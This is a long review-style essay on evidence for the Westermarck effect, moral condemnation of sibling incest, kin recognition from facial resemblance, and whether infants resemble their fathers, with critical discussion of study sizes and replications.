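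Siblings who looked more alike reported slightly less contact, the opposite of what we would expect if likeness attracted siblings to each other. Most of them had presumably grown up together, though, so resemblance might affect siblings who first meet as adults differently.

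## Moral judgements of incest between other people

Ratings of disgust at sex with one's own brother or sister have limits. Almost all the women in the 2007 study chose the top of the scale, people attracted to a sibling might not admit it, and people without siblings have no real sibling to imagine. Some researchers have therefore asked participants how wrong incest is between people they don't know. Everyone can judge the same act and has less reason to hide what they think.

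This method relies on Westermarck's view that the incest taboo grew out of people's own aversion to incest. He thought people experience other people's acts as if they were their own, so an act that would disgust them personally seems wrong when somebody else does it. If he was right, a woman who grew up with a brother should condemn incest between strangers more strongly than a woman who didn't. If people learn the taboo only from their culture, whom they grew up with shouldn't affect their judgement.

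### Two surveys of students

In *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) asked 186 students in Santa Barbara, California, to rank 19 acts by how wrong they were, from smoking marijuana to child molestation. The same ranking task appears in their 2007 paper. They measured how strongly each student condemned sibling incest by averaging the ranks the student gave to sex and to marriage between a brother and sister, with a higher rank meaning more wrong. They also added up the years each student had lived with each opposite-sex sibling before turning 18, so a man who had spent his whole childhood with two older sisters had a total of 36 years.

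Among the 112 students with an opposite-sex sibling, those who had lived with one for more years condemned sibling incest more strongly (a correlation of 0.29 overall, 0.40 for men and 0.23 for women). These effects are modest, with the overall correlation accounting for only about 8% of the differences between students. Relatedness to the siblings also predicted condemnation (0.18), but not after the researchers controlled for years of living together. Among the 13 students whose opposite-sex siblings were all step-siblings or adopted, the correlation with years of living together was 0.61, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

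Lieberman and colleagues also tested whether culture influenced these judgements. Students' own attitudes to sex had almost no correlation with how they ranked sibling incest (0.02). Their parents' strictness about sex had a weak correlation (0.15), which shrank further after controlling for the years students had lived with a sibling. The researchers concluded that judgements of incest come from a different mental system from the one that governs culturally transmitted values.

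Fessler and Navarrete think this goes too far. General strictness about sex is a poor measure of what a culture teaches about incest. They also point to the students who had never lived with their opposite-sex sibling, who still gave sibling incest an average rank of 9.4, compared with 11.5 for those who had. If culture contributed nothing, one would expect these students to put it much lower. (The 9.4 comes from only about 11 people, judging by the reported test statistic.)

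For their own survey, Fessler and Navarrete asked 233 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to read about an adult brother and sister who share a home, begin a sexual relationship and pose as husband and wife. Neighbours discover the truth and the police arrest the couple. The students rated their disgust and how comfortable they would be living near or working with the pair, and proposed a fine and a prison sentence. The researchers combined the answers into one score.

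Women with a brother scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than women without one, and men with a sister scored 0.31 higher than men without one. It made no difference whether they were full siblings or step-siblings. But the best predictor was the student's general attitude to crime, punishment and sexual freedom. Students whose views were one standard deviation stricter scored about half a standard deviation higher. Fessler and Navarrete conclude that both culture and childhood experience shape people's feelings about incest.

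Growing up with a sibling had a larger effect on men's judgements in the Santa Barbara survey and on women's in the Los Angeles survey, although the difference in Los Angeles wasn't significant. In Santa Barbara, years together after the age of ten also added to men's condemnation (0.37) but not to women's (0.03). Lieberman and colleagues suggest that women need less evidence before treating someone as a brother, because having a child with a close relative harms a woman's reproductive success more than a man's.

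### Years with a same-sex sibling

Brothers and sisters live together for longer when their parents stay married, and such parents may be more religious or traditional. Students from these families might condemn incest because of their upbringing rather than because of the years they lived with a sibling.

A child's sex is a matter of chance, so a stable or devout family keeps two sisters together for as long as a brother and sister. If the type of family were responsible, years with a same-sex sibling should predict condemnation as well as years with an opposite-sex sibling. In the 2003 survey, years with a same-sex sibling didn't predict it (a correlation of 0.01 among 113 students, against 0.29 for opposite-sex siblings).

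Lieberman and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 2007 paper, counting only students with a single opposite-sex sibling so that they could link each judgement to one relationship. The sample was the one from 2003, since the number, sex and ages of the students match. Among the 47 students who hadn't seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, the correlation between years with that sibling and moral judgement was 0.38. For years with a same-sex sibling it was −0.01, among 30 students. These groups are so small that the true value of the first correlation could be as low as 0.10 and that of the second as high as 0.35. The 2003 comparison is better evidence because it has more people.

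Years with an opposite-sex sibling didn't predict harsher judgements of crimes such as rape, assault or robbery, which also counts against a general effect of strict upbringing. They did predict harsher judgements of sex between a mother and son (0.30), about as well as they predicted judgements of sex between siblings (0.27). Lieberman and colleagues think this is a side effect, because students who lived longer with a sibling had usually lived longer with their mother too. If they are right, years with a sibling can be a proxy for something else about the family that affects judgements of incest.

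The comparison also can't rule out an explanation that Fessler and Navarrete credit to John Hartung and Allen Johnson. Parents may teach that sibling incest is wrong mainly to children who have an opposite-sex sibling, since otherwise the question hardly arises, and they could keep teaching it for as long as the siblings live together. Hartung expected parents to press the lesson harder on sons. Fessler and Navarrete reply that their own data hint at a stronger effect in women, but the correlation in Santa Barbara was larger for men, as Hartung would predict.

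A French study, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (Lespiau and Kaminski, 2016), found a different pattern. It gave 140 women a story about a single, secret and protected sexual encounter between two relatives. The longer a woman had lived with a sister, the more disgust she felt and the less moral she found the act. Years lived with a brother had no significant effect on disgust, and their effect on moral judgement was just short of significance (p = 0.052).

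Lespiau and Kaminski suggest that women may identify more readily with a sister, and that a sister risks more than a brother because she could become pregnant. Some of the stories featured the participant herself or her actual siblings, which could have distorted the comparison. The estimated effects of sisters and brothers on moral judgement were similar in size, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the study doesn't show that sisters matter more. But if years with a sister were a valid check on family background, they should have had no effect, so the result makes the check less convincing, at least for women.

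### Condemnation without an opposite-sex sibling

In *You make me sick*, Royzman, Leeman and Sabini (2008) argue that people condemn incest between other people because they have learned that it is wrong. They used a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. In a second version, Mark and Julie are unrelated but lived in the same house from age 1 to 18, sharing baths and bedtime stories.

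In the larger of two experiments, with 232 participants, 92.1% of those who read about sex between siblings said it was wrong, compared with 28.6% of those who read about sex between unrelated people who had grown up in the same home. Their judgements evidently depended on whether the couple were related, not on whether they had grown up together. An earlier experiment with 85 students included a third version, in which the couple had met at college. The students found sex between the childhood housemates more disgusting than sex between the college friends, but were no more likely to call it wrong.

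Royzman and colleagues also question whether empathy could produce the reaction. A man who imagines himself in Mark's place imagines sex with Julie, who isn't his sister. To feel the aversion, he has to imagine his own sister instead, which a man without a sister can't do. Yet participants without an opposite-sex sibling condemned the sibling couple almost as strongly as those with one (6.6 against 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10) and reported similar levels of nausea. Years spent with opposite-sex siblings didn't significantly predict nausea either.

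This is good evidence that people can condemn incest without having developed an aversion to a sibling, but weaker evidence that the aversion adds nothing to their condemnation. The gap of 0.6 points was in the direction Westermarck would predict, and with the reported p-value of 0.31, the true gap could be as large as half a standard deviation, which is larger than the effects in Los Angeles. Most condemnation may come from the shared taboo, and growing up with a sibling may make that condemnation somewhat stronger.

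### Judging by the cost to one's genes

Incest between a person's relatives harms that person's own genetic interests. If a man's brother and sister have a sickly child, he loses a healthy nephew or niece. In 2012 Jan Antfolk, Debra Lieberman and Pekka Santtila published a study of how disgust varies with such harm. According to Lespiau and Kaminski, participants felt less disgust at incest between strangers than at incest that involved themselves or their relatives.

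Antfolk, Lieberman and colleagues (2018) tested the idea more precisely in *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*. Inclusive fitness counts a person's own reproduction and that of their relatives, weighted by relatedness. The judge's loss of inclusive fitness from a pairing is the child's loss of fitness multiplied by the sum of the judge's relatedness to each partner. A person's relatedness to themselves is 1. The researchers assumed a loss of 30% for the child of full siblings, 15% for half-siblings and 7.5% for cousins. The last row of the table applies the formula to strangers, whom the study didn't include.

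| Pairing | Loss in the child | Judge's relatedness to the two partners | Cost to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself and a full sibling | 0.30 | 1 + 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Two of one's full siblings | 0.30 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Oneself and a half-sibling | 0.15 | 1 + 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Oneself and a cousin | 0.075 | 1 + 0.125 | 0.08 |
| A brother and sister who are strangers | 0.30 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The 2,353 participants came from a random sample of the Finnish population. They saw pairs of scenarios naming their own relatives and chose the one they would rather avoid. The difference in cost between the two scenarios correctly predicted 83.6% of 27,364 choices, while guessing would get half right. It did about as well when neither scenario involved the participant (84.2%). When two scenarios had equal costs, participants' certainty that the relatives were really theirs predicted most of the choices.

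These results fit the theory, but simpler rules would predict many of the same choices. Someone who thinks that incest is worse the closer the relationship, and worse still when it involves oneself, would usually make the choices the formula predicts. This simpler rule and the formula differ in cases such as the second and third rows, where the formula implies that people should object more to sex between two of their siblings than to having sex with a half-sibling themselves. The overall success rate combines choices that separate the two with choices that don't. Antfolk and colleagues argue that culture is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because laws usually punish sex with full and half-siblings equally, but customs can distinguish degrees of kinship even where laws don't.

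Moral judgement seems to follow the formula less closely than emotion does. In the French study, negative feelings were strongest when the story involved the participant or her sibling, but moral judgement depended on how closely the partners were related to each other, not on whether they were related to the participant. The formula also can't explain why people condemn incest between strangers, which does them no harm.

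### From aversion to taboo

Freud objected that an aversion to incest would make the taboo unnecessary. One answer is that the aversion doesn't develop in everyone, so there is still behaviour for a rule to forbid. Babchishin and colleagues note that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do.

The anthropologist Robin Fox argued that if a society keeps brothers and sisters apart in childhood, they won't develop much sexual aversion to each other, and the society will need strict rules to keep them apart as adults. Fox found this pattern in six cultures. Fessler and Navarrete report that Naomi Quinn found it in 38 more, but that the separation usually began between the ages of five and eight, after years of close contact. Sexual play in childhood also went with stricter rules for adults, the opposite of what Fox's theory predicts.

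Melvin Ember made nearly the reverse prediction about cousins. He reasoned that if people marry within their own community, cousins grow up together and become averse to each other, and the community turns this aversion into a ban on cousin marriage. Among 717 cultures, communities that married internally were more likely to ban it than communities with no preference. Ember had also expected communities that married outsiders to be the least likely to ban it, but they weren't. Anyone who accepts both Fox's view that strict rules make up for a missing aversion and Ember's view that they express an existing one needs to specify in advance which to expect. Otherwise, almost any pattern of rules will seem to support the theory.

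It is harder to explain how a feeling about one's own sibling could become a rule for everyone. *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* (Cofnas, 2020) discusses two gaps in Westermarck's account. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that the taboo is about siblings, although the aversion is to people one grew up with. If the taboo came from the aversion, it should forbid sex between childhood housemates, which most of Royzman's participants didn't think was wrong. Arthur Wolf raised the second problem, that the aversion concerns only one's own conduct, while the taboo concerns everyone's.

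Neven Sesardic, another philosopher, replied to Williams that people needn't know what causes their feelings. A man who feels averse to his sister will probably think he feels this way because she is his sister, since "sister" is a more natural category than "person I lived with as a child". Cofnas objects that this category may seem natural only because societies already have rules about brothers and sisters. But he accepts that early humans would easily have recognised mothers and their offspring, and perhaps also that one woman's children belonged together, which may be enough to support Sesardic's reply.

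To solve Wolf's problem, Fessler and Navarrete propose "egocentric empathy", in which people react to an act as if they were doing it themselves and ignore how the other person feels. For example, an adult who watches a baby happily eat faeces feels disgusted although the baby doesn't. Fessler and Navarrete suggest that natural selection didn't remove this tendency because acts that provoke disgust or fear, such as touching rotten meat or attracting a predator, often endanger bystanders too. Lieberman and colleagues suggest instead that most of the people our ancestors could influence were relatives, so interfering with incest usually protected our ancestors' own genes. Fessler and Navarrete doubt this, because a mind that can tell close kin from distant kin should also be able to ignore incest between fictional strangers.

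Even if empathy spreads the disgust, Cofnas argues that there is little evidence that disgust then leads people to judge an act wrong. In one experiment, people hypnotised to feel disgust at a particular word judged a harmless act more harshly when it was described with that word. But their average rating was only 14 on a scale where 100 meant extremely wrong, compared with 2.7 for the others. People also find eating pig brains disgusting without thinking it immoral. Royzman et al. (2011) report that in their earlier work, beliefs about harm predicted condemnation of sibling incest better than negative feelings did.

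The kibbutz survey by Lieberman and Lobel comes closest to a direct test. In one of its two samples, years spent with opposite-sex peers had no significant effect on moral judgements of sex between peers. In the other, people who had spent more years with opposite-sex peers ranked such sex as somewhat more wrong (a correlation of 0.34), and their own aversion accounted for the link. But this sample ranked sex between peers as less wrong on average than speeding. Cofnas concludes that the aversion didn't produce a taboo. The data are still consistent with a smaller effect, in which aversion changes how strongly a person condemns an act.

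Cofnas prefers the explanation that people noticed that children of close relatives were more often disabled. In a small society everyone would share the burden of raising them, so everyone would have a reason to forbid such unions. This would explain why the rule applies to siblings and to other people's conduct, and many societies could have kept the rule after forgetting the reason. It also allows for exceptions, such as the many traditional societies that had no rule about sibling incest, and Roman Egypt, where commoners seem to have favoured marriage between brothers and sisters for at least two and a half centuries. But it doesn't explain why students who lived longer with a sister should condemn incest more strongly. If that finding is real, personal aversion probably affects how firmly people hold the taboo, even if it didn't create it.

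## Faces that resemble one's own

Growing up together and seeing one's mother care for a baby are cues only to relatives whom a person knew as a child. A man could not use these cues to recognise a half-sister whom his father had with a woman in another camp, but her face might reveal the relationship, because relatives tend to look alike. Recognising kin by such resemblance is called phenotype matching, and ground squirrels may recognise sisters from other nests this way. Psychologists have studied whether people can see kinship in faces, and whether they treat strangers differently when those strangers look like them.

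### Judging kinship from photographs

Most tests of whether people can recognise kinship between others use strangers' faces. Volunteers look at photographs and decide whether two people are related, rate how alike they look, or match relatives from a larger set. They do better than chance with siblings and with parents and children. Fasolt (2021), in *Third Party Kinship Recognition*, used three-dimensional images to test which features people use. Some images showed only the shape of the face, some only its surface (skin texture and tone, and eye and eyebrow colour), and some both. Volunteers could detect kinship from shape or surface alone, and they combined the two when they had both. They were less accurate when the faces were smiling, although Fasolt had expected the opposite.

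According to *Facial Kinship Verification*, a 2022 review, people judge kinship from faces more accurately for pairs of the same sex than for mixed pairs, and for siblings than for parents and children. They also do better when they can see both of a child's parents. In most of these tests, though, volunteers could use other clues, such as ethnicity and age, and they sometimes recognised a celebrity.

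Photographs used to test whether viewers can match relatives can contain clues other than facial resemblance. Fasolt describes an experiment in which chimpanzees matched pictures of mothers with their sons but not with their daughters. The psychologist John Vokey found that people showed the same bias with the original pictures, but not after Vokey removed clues in how the faces were framed.

Facial resemblance is a weak cue on its own because people judge relatedness from faces with only modest accuracy. Suppose someone judges 65% of sibling pairs and 35% of unrelated pairs to be related. If one pair in ten are siblings, only 17% of the pairs this person judges to be related actually are. The expected relatedness of those pairs is about 0.09, so Hamilton's rule would favour helping only if the benefit were more than about 12 times the cost.

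People may judge whether two others are related largely by how alike they look. Maloney and Dal Martello found in 2006 that ratings of how similar two children looked very closely predicted whether other people would take them for siblings. DeBruine and colleagues (2009), who describe that study in *Kin recognition signals in adult faces*, found that the two judgements differed slightly for adult faces. A preregistered study by Hansen and colleagues (2020), *Kin recognition and perceived facial similarity*, again found the two judgements highly correlated but not the same. A bigger age gap between two people made volunteers less likely to judge them related, whether or not they were, but it lowered similarity ratings only for real siblings. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the 2020 study as a successful replication, in an entry also titled *Kin recognition signals in adult faces*.

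*Firstborns' Disadvantage in Kinship Detection* reported that later-born people in two countries were better than firstborns at matching the faces of strangers who were related to each other. The proposed reason was that a firstborn can watch the mother with each new baby, while a younger child has to rely on other cues, such as looks. But Fasolt tested this with photographs of child siblings and found no advantage for later-borns.

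Fasolt also compared three common tasks (judging kinship, rating similarity and matching) using the same set of faces. People's responses on the three tasks were correlated, but accuracy differed between tasks, as did the apparent effects of the faces' age and sex. Some disagreements between studies may therefore come from the choice of task.

Seeing that two strangers are related is a different skill from recognising one's own relatives. Fasolt suggests that it could be a by-product of recognising one's own kin, or that it helped our ancestors predict who would take whose side. There is some evidence that other primates use faces to recognise their own kin. Free-ranging rhesus macaques looked for different lengths of time at photographs of paternal half-siblings they had never met and photographs of unrelated monkeys, which suggests that they could tell them apart.

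### Making a face that resembles the viewer

To test whether people respond to their own likeness, researchers photograph a participant and mark the same points on that face and on a stranger's, such as the corners of the eyes and points along the jaw. A computer then moves the stranger's points part of the way towards the participant's, and may also mix the colours of the two faces. This produces a new face that looks somewhat like the participant's.

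To make a male face that resembles a particular woman, researchers usually measure how her face differs from the average woman's and apply part of that difference to a man's face. If her nose is 4 millimetres longer than average, a 50% version lengthens the man's nose by 2 millimetres. The psychologist Lisa DeBruine calls the resulting faces "virtual siblings". A simple blend of the woman's face with the man's would make him look feminine.

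Blending can make a face more attractive, because faces closer to the average tend to look better. Participants must therefore compare blends of their own face with blends of somebody else's. Some faces are also more appealing regardless of whose features they contain, so other people have to judge the same images. If Anna and Beth each find their own virtual brother more trustworthy than the other does, the difference can't come from one of the faces looking more honest.

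Participants also must not notice the manipulation, so DeBruine took the photographs in advance on a pretext and afterwards asked people what they had noticed. In faces of their own sex, participants failed to detect a resemblance of up to about 50%.

### The trust game

DeBruine published the best-known of these experiments in 2002, while at McMaster University in Canada. Twenty-four students played a game for money with pictured partners of their own sex. The students believed these partners were at other universities, but a computer made the partners' moves. Half the partners' faces contained the student's features and half contained another person's.

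In each round, the first player could either accept a sum of 2 to 5 dollars for each player or trust the second player to divide a larger sum.

| What happens | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player doesn't trust | X | X |
| First player trusts, second shares | X + 1 | X + 1 |
| First player trusts, second is selfish | X − 1 | X + 2 |

When the students played first, they trusted partners more than two-thirds of the time if the partners resembled them and half the time if they did not, according to McMaster Daily News' *Facing the truth*. When the students played second, they were no more likely to share with partners who resembled them than with other partners.

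DeBruine suggested that Hamilton's rule could explain the difference. If the second player shares with probability u, and a dollar for a partner of relatedness r is worth r dollars to oneself, trusting is worthwhile when r > (1 − 2u)/(2 − u). If partners share 40% of the time, the threshold is 0.125, the relatedness of first cousins. If they share half the time, any relatedness is enough. But a second player who shares gives up one dollar to provide two, which is worthwhile only when r is above 0.5, so sharing with a full sibling only breaks even. This explanation came after the results, and it can't be complete, because students sometimes shared with partners who didn't resemble them.

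As a control, another 24 students, whose own features weren't in the faces, played against the same faces and treated the two sets alike. Ten judges rated the faces that had resembled the original players as, if anything, slightly less attractive than the others, so good looks didn't explain the trust.

The result is famous but uncertain. Of the students, 11 saw faces blended in shape and colour, and 13 saw faces blended only in shape. Both groups trusted their own likenesses more, but DeBruine's significance tests counted only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, the larger group's result would fall just short of significance. Scienceverse's *Kinship and Prosocial Behaviour Postregistration*, a reanalysis of the data, gives an interval for the effect of 0.02 to 0.98 extra trusting moves out of three, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

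### Trust and sexual appeal

If people merely like faces that resemble their own, they should rate those faces higher on everything, since people usually credit attractive faces with other good qualities. If they treat resemblance as a sign of kinship, a similar face of the opposite sex should seem more trustworthy but less sexually appealing. General liking can't easily produce both effects, so measuring both tests the kinship explanation much more strictly than measuring liking alone.

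In DeBruine's 2004 experiment, 53 men and 55 women each saw seven faces in every possible pair and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Among faces of their own sex, both men and women were more likely than other participants to choose those that resembled them (p = 0.001 for men and less than 0.001 for women). Among faces of the opposite sex, men showed no detectable preference for resemblance (p = 0.48), and women's preference (p = 0.044) was not significant after correction for the number of tests. DeBruine argued that people judge their own sex by general goodwill, which kinship should increase, and the opposite sex partly as potential mates.

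In DeBruine's 2005 experiment, 66 men and 78 women judged faces of the opposite sex. Compared with other participants, they found the faces that resembled their own more trustworthy, no more or less attractive for a long relationship, and less attractive for a short one. DeBruine had predicted that resemblance would reduce attractiveness most for a short relationship, where sexual attraction matters most, and that trust would partly offset this in a long one.

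In 2011 DeBruine and colleagues tested whether women's family experience affected how they responded to faces resembling their own. They made a virtual brother and a virtual sister for each of 156 women, then paired women of similar age and had each judge both women's virtual siblings. DeBruine describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Family*. The women trusted their own virtual siblings more than the women they were paired with did. Women without brothers were relatively attracted to their virtual brothers, but women with brothers found the resemblance off-putting, especially if they had a younger brother or more than one. Having brothers didn't affect trust, and the number of sisters didn't affect either judgement.

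The effect of a younger brother is what we would expect if these women had seen their mother care for him as a newborn. But the 2011 study included only women, so it doesn't show whether growing up with sisters affects men in the same way.

### Familiarity and feelings about one's family

People often come to like what they have seen many times, and most people see their own face every day. Familiarity could therefore lead people to like a face that resembles their own without treating it as kin. DeBruine tested this in 2002 by comparing famous faces with unknown ones. On average, 20 students trusted the famous faces 1.40 times out of three and the unknown faces 1.25 times. The difference wasn't significant, but DeBruine accepted that knowing a face from films may differ from knowing it from life.

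Watkins (2011) cites research that strengthens familiarity as an alternative explanation for the 2004 result. Looking at faces of one sex makes people like similar faces of that sex more, but has less or no effect on their liking for similar faces of the other sex. A woman who sees herself in the mirror every day might therefore prefer women who look like her, but not men. DeBruine addressed familiarity in a second experiment, in which 78 students judged how average or typical the faces looked. Students rated faces that resembled their own as more typical than other students rated the same faces, and the effect was not significantly weaker for the opposite sex. DeBruine took this to mean that familiarity with faces of one sex carries over to faces of the other. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between same-sex and opposite-sex faces, and finding a face typical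 isn't the same as liking it.

Familiarity fits the later experiments less well. It can't explain why people trusted the same faces more but found them less attractive for a short-term relationship. It also wrongly predicts that women with brothers will like male faces with their family's features more, because they have seen more of them.

Some psychologists propose another explanation, called transference, in which feelings about people one knows spread to strangers who look like them. A woman who trusts her brother and is repelled by the thought of sex with him might feel some of that trust and aversion towards a man with a similar nose. This would produce the whole pattern, including the effect of having brothers, without a mental process specialised for detecting kinship from faces.

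Transference is hard to separate from phenotype matching. Our ancestors had no mirrors, so they would have had to learn what relatives look like from the people around them, as sweat bees learn the smell of their nestmates. DeBruine proposed testing adopted people. If they respond more to faces like their own than to faces like their adoptive family's, they must be using themselves as the template. If they respond to faces like their adoptive family's, they have learned the template from the people around them, but that would fit both transference and phenotype matching.

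In the study *Social Preference in Preschoolers*, five-year-olds preferred classmates who resembled them to blends of two strangers, without knowing that some pictures contained their own features. They also preferred faces that resembled someone they had seen twice before, but results from the comparison group did not clearly support familiarity as the explanation, so the study left that question open.

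### Experiments that found no effect

*Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* (Giang, Bell and Buchner, 2012) is the most thorough study to find no effect of facial resemblance on trust. In it, 58 German students each played a game with 40 partners of their own sex. Twenty of the partners' faces contained 40% of the student's own face, and the other 20 contained 40% of another participant's. In each round the student invested 15 or 30 cents, and the partner either matched the investment or put in nothing. The computer added a third to the total and split it equally between them.

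The students invested no more with partners who resembled them (p = 0.87), even in the first rounds, before they had learned much about how partners behaved. They also didn't rate these partners as more likeable (p = 0.22). When they couldn't remember whether a partner had cheated, they were no more likely to guess that someone who looked like them had been honest (p = 0.41). They did remember faces like their own better, with a score of 0.44 against 0.37, so the resemblance affected them in some way.

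Giang and colleagues also checked whether the blends looked like relatives. Sixteen judges rated some of the participants and their blends as more closely related than real parents and children of the same sex, photographed at similar ages. The resemblance was therefore strong enough for people to see kinship in it, but it had no effect on the game.

Differences in the rules can't easily explain the conflict with DeBruine's trust game. If the partner cooperated, investing 30 cents instead of 15 earned both players 5 cents more. If the partner cheated, the student ended up with 5 cents less and the partner with 10 cents more. These are DeBruine's payoffs on a smaller scale, so Hamilton's rule predicts the same response to kinship in both games. The stakes were also similar, because DeBruine paid students for only one round in 16, so a dollar in any round was worth about 6 cents.

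Giang and colleagues object that participants in DeBruine's tasks choose between versions of the same face, so they can choose only by resemblance. The objection is fair for the judgements of attractiveness and trustworthiness, but not for the trust game, in which students saw one partner at a time and the base faces were those of real strangers. The 2012 experiment was more than twice the size of DeBruine's and would very probably have detected a moderate effect, though not a small one. Giang and colleagues had used the same game to show that people invest more with partners who have likeable faces, so it can detect differences in trust. They suggest that resemblance might matter more for help given without expecting anything in return, which their game didn't measure.

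In a set of experiments on voting, researchers blended politicians' faces with those of voters. Only one experiment found a general preference for the candidate who resembled the voter. In the rest, resemblance had an effect only in combination with other factors, and those combinations didn't reliably recur.

Lindová, Little and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Partnership Status on Preferences for Facial Self-Resemblance*, asked 120 students in Prague to choose between pairs of faces. One face in each pair was closer to the student's own, and the other differed from the average in the opposite direction. The average scores for trustworthiness and for short-term and long-term attractiveness were all between 4.45 and 4.49, very close to the 4.5 that meant no preference. This method is noisier than DeBruine's, because the face closer to a good-looking student's own will tend to look better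 to everybody, but the noise should roughly balance out across 120 people.

Students without a partner leaned towards dissimilar faces for a short relationship (4.20, p = 0.056). From this and a second experiment, Lindová and colleagues concluded that single people prefer dissimilar faces, and explained this as a way of avoiding inbreeding. However, single people also preferred dissimilar faces of their own sex, which avoiding inbreeding can't explain.

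Studies of attraction differ on whether men or women avoid faces that resemble their own. In *Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) blended from 0% to 50% of participants' faces into faces of the opposite sex. Men preferred the version without any of their own face, and women had no preference. In the experiment with siblings' faces described in an earlier section, women were the ones who disliked the resemblance. Zhuang's result could also reflect men's preference for average faces, because the 0% version was the closest to average.

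### Attraction below awareness

The psychologists Chris Fraley and Michael Marks argued in 2010 that resemblance to relatives attracts people until they become aware of it, as Freud would have predicted. In their first experiment, participants saw a photograph of either their own opposite-sex parent or somebody else's, too briefly to notice it, and then rated the sexual attractiveness of strangers. Those shown their own parent gave higher ratings. In the second, participants preferred faces blended with some of their own. When participants in the third believed that the faces implied a genetic relationship, the preference reversed.

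Debra Lieberman, Daniel Fessler and Adam Smith replied in 2011 that Fraley and Marks had misapplied ideas from evolutionary biology and social psychology, and that existing findings on kin detection and mate choice could explain the results. The aversion Westermarck described is to people one grew up with, so people could still be attracted to strangers who look slightly familiar. The hidden photograph of a parent may also have given participants a warm feeling that they attributed to the stranger's face because they didn't know its source.

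I think the reply successfully defends Westermarck but does not resolve the conflict with DeBruine's 2005 experiment. Participants in both DeBruine's experiment and the second one were unaware that the faces were partly made from their own, yet the two groups reacted in opposite ways.

In *Is Beauty in the Face of the Beholder?*, participants saw several altered photographs of their romantic partner and preferred the one with 22% of their own face blended in, although they couldn't tell which one it was. The proposed explanation, called optimal outbreeding, is that people look for a balance between mating with relatives and mating with people too different from themselves. This idea is hard to refute unless researchers specify beforehand how much resemblance is too much. Otherwise, they can explain any attraction by saying the resemblance was below that point and any aversion by saying it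 was above.

### Couples and speed dates

Many studies have found that couples resemble each other in face, personality and attitudes. In one, raters judged that women's partners looked more like the women's brothers than other men did. One might expect the opposite if resemblance put people off.

Tea-Makorn and Kosinski (2020) compared photographs of 517 couples at the start of their marriages and 20 to 69 years later. Spouses' faces were already similar in the early photographs and didn't grow more alike, so the likeness must come from how people pair up. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Zajonc and colleagues had reported that couples come to look alike by living together.

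Couples may look alike without either partner preferring faces like their own. People mostly marry within their own region and ethnic group, whose members look more like them than outsiders do. An average-looking person also resembles other people more than an unusual-looking person does, and average faces are attractive. The resemblance of couples is therefore evidence against a strong aversion to faces like one's own, but it is little evidence for or against a weak one.

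A large speed-dating study led by Amy Zhao of the University of Queensland avoided some of these problems (PsyPost, *Facial attraction*, 2023). The researchers observed 2,285 three-minute dates between 682 single students, who then rated each other's looks and how kind and understanding the other person seemed. They measured how similar the two faces were from photographs, so the result didn't depend on the participants' own judgements. Those judgements could have been biased, because Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) showed that people see a partner who has treated them well in a trust game as looking more like them.

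Students rated dates who looked more like them as slightly kinder and more understanding. Each standard deviation of similarity went with a rating 0.07 standard deviations higher, or 0.08 after allowing for ethnicity and for how average the faces were. Similarity also went with higher ratings of facial attractiveness (0.06), but not significantly after allowing for averageness (0.03). Similarity accounts for roughly half of one per cent of the differences in kindness ratings. This effect is in line with DeBruine's finding on trust, but it is so small that an experiment the size of Giang's would usually miss it.

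No meta-analysis seems to have pooled the experiments on trust or on attraction. The effect on trust has better support than the loss of sexual appeal, since it appeared in the trust game, in some later experiments and, weakly, on the dates. The evidence for the loss of sexual appeal comes mainly from DeBruine's own experiments, and neither Lindová's students nor Zhao's daters showed it overall. Stronger evidence would require another team to repeat the 2005 design on a large scale and register its predictions for trust and short-term appeal beforehand.

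## Fathers and children who look like them

A woman who gives birth can be almost certain that the baby is hers, but her partner needs other evidence that he is the father. Some evolutionary psychologists think he gets it partly from the baby's looks. This would work only if babies look enough like their fathers for the likeness to be informative, and if fathers respond to it. Comments about a baby's looks are not reliable evidence of resemblance, because parents and relatives may see, or claim to see, a likeness that strangers can't.

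### Whether babies look like their fathers

In 1995 the American psychologists Nicholas Christenfeld and Emily Hill reported in Nature that one-year-olds look more like their fathers than their mothers. They argued that this could benefit a baby, because a man who was sure the child was his would do more for it.

Christenfeld and Hill collected photographs of the parents in 24 families, and of a child from each family at ages 1, 10 and 20. Judges saw a child with three men or three women, one of whom was the parent, and rated how much each adult looked like the child. The researchers counted a judge as correct if the real parent got the highest rating, which would happen a third of the time by chance. According to the Roanoke Times' *You Really Have Your Dad's* (1995), the 122 participants picked the right father of a one-year-old about half the time. They did no better than chance with the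 mothers of one-year-olds, or with either parent of the older children.

Two research groups tried to replicate Christenfeld and Hill's 1995 result. In Belgium, Brédart and French (1999), in *Do Babies Resemble Their Fathers More Than Their Mothers?*, showed 180 students photographs of children from 28 families and asked them to pick each child's parent from three adults. French, Brédart and colleagues (2000), in *The Resemblance of One-year-old Infants to Their Fathers*, had 44 students judge new photographs from 32 families. They report that this experiment and an earlier, unpublished one with 200 people both failed to reproduce the result, and that Christenfeld and Hill declined to share their photographs. In Italy, Bressan and Grassi (2004), in *Parental resemblance in one-year-olds and the Gaussian curve*, showed 40 infants and their parents to 80 judges.

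| Photographs | Child's age | Right father picked | Right mother picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 28 families | 1 | 43% | 40% |
| Belgium, 28 families | 3 | 44% | 44% |
| Belgium, 28 families | 5 | 47% | 47% |
| Belgium, 32 other families | 1 | 38% | 40% |
| Italy, 40 families | about 1 | 48% | 50% |

None of the differences between fathers and mothers was significant. Averaged over the roughly 100 one-year-olds in these samples, judges picked the right father 43% of the time and the right mother 44%.

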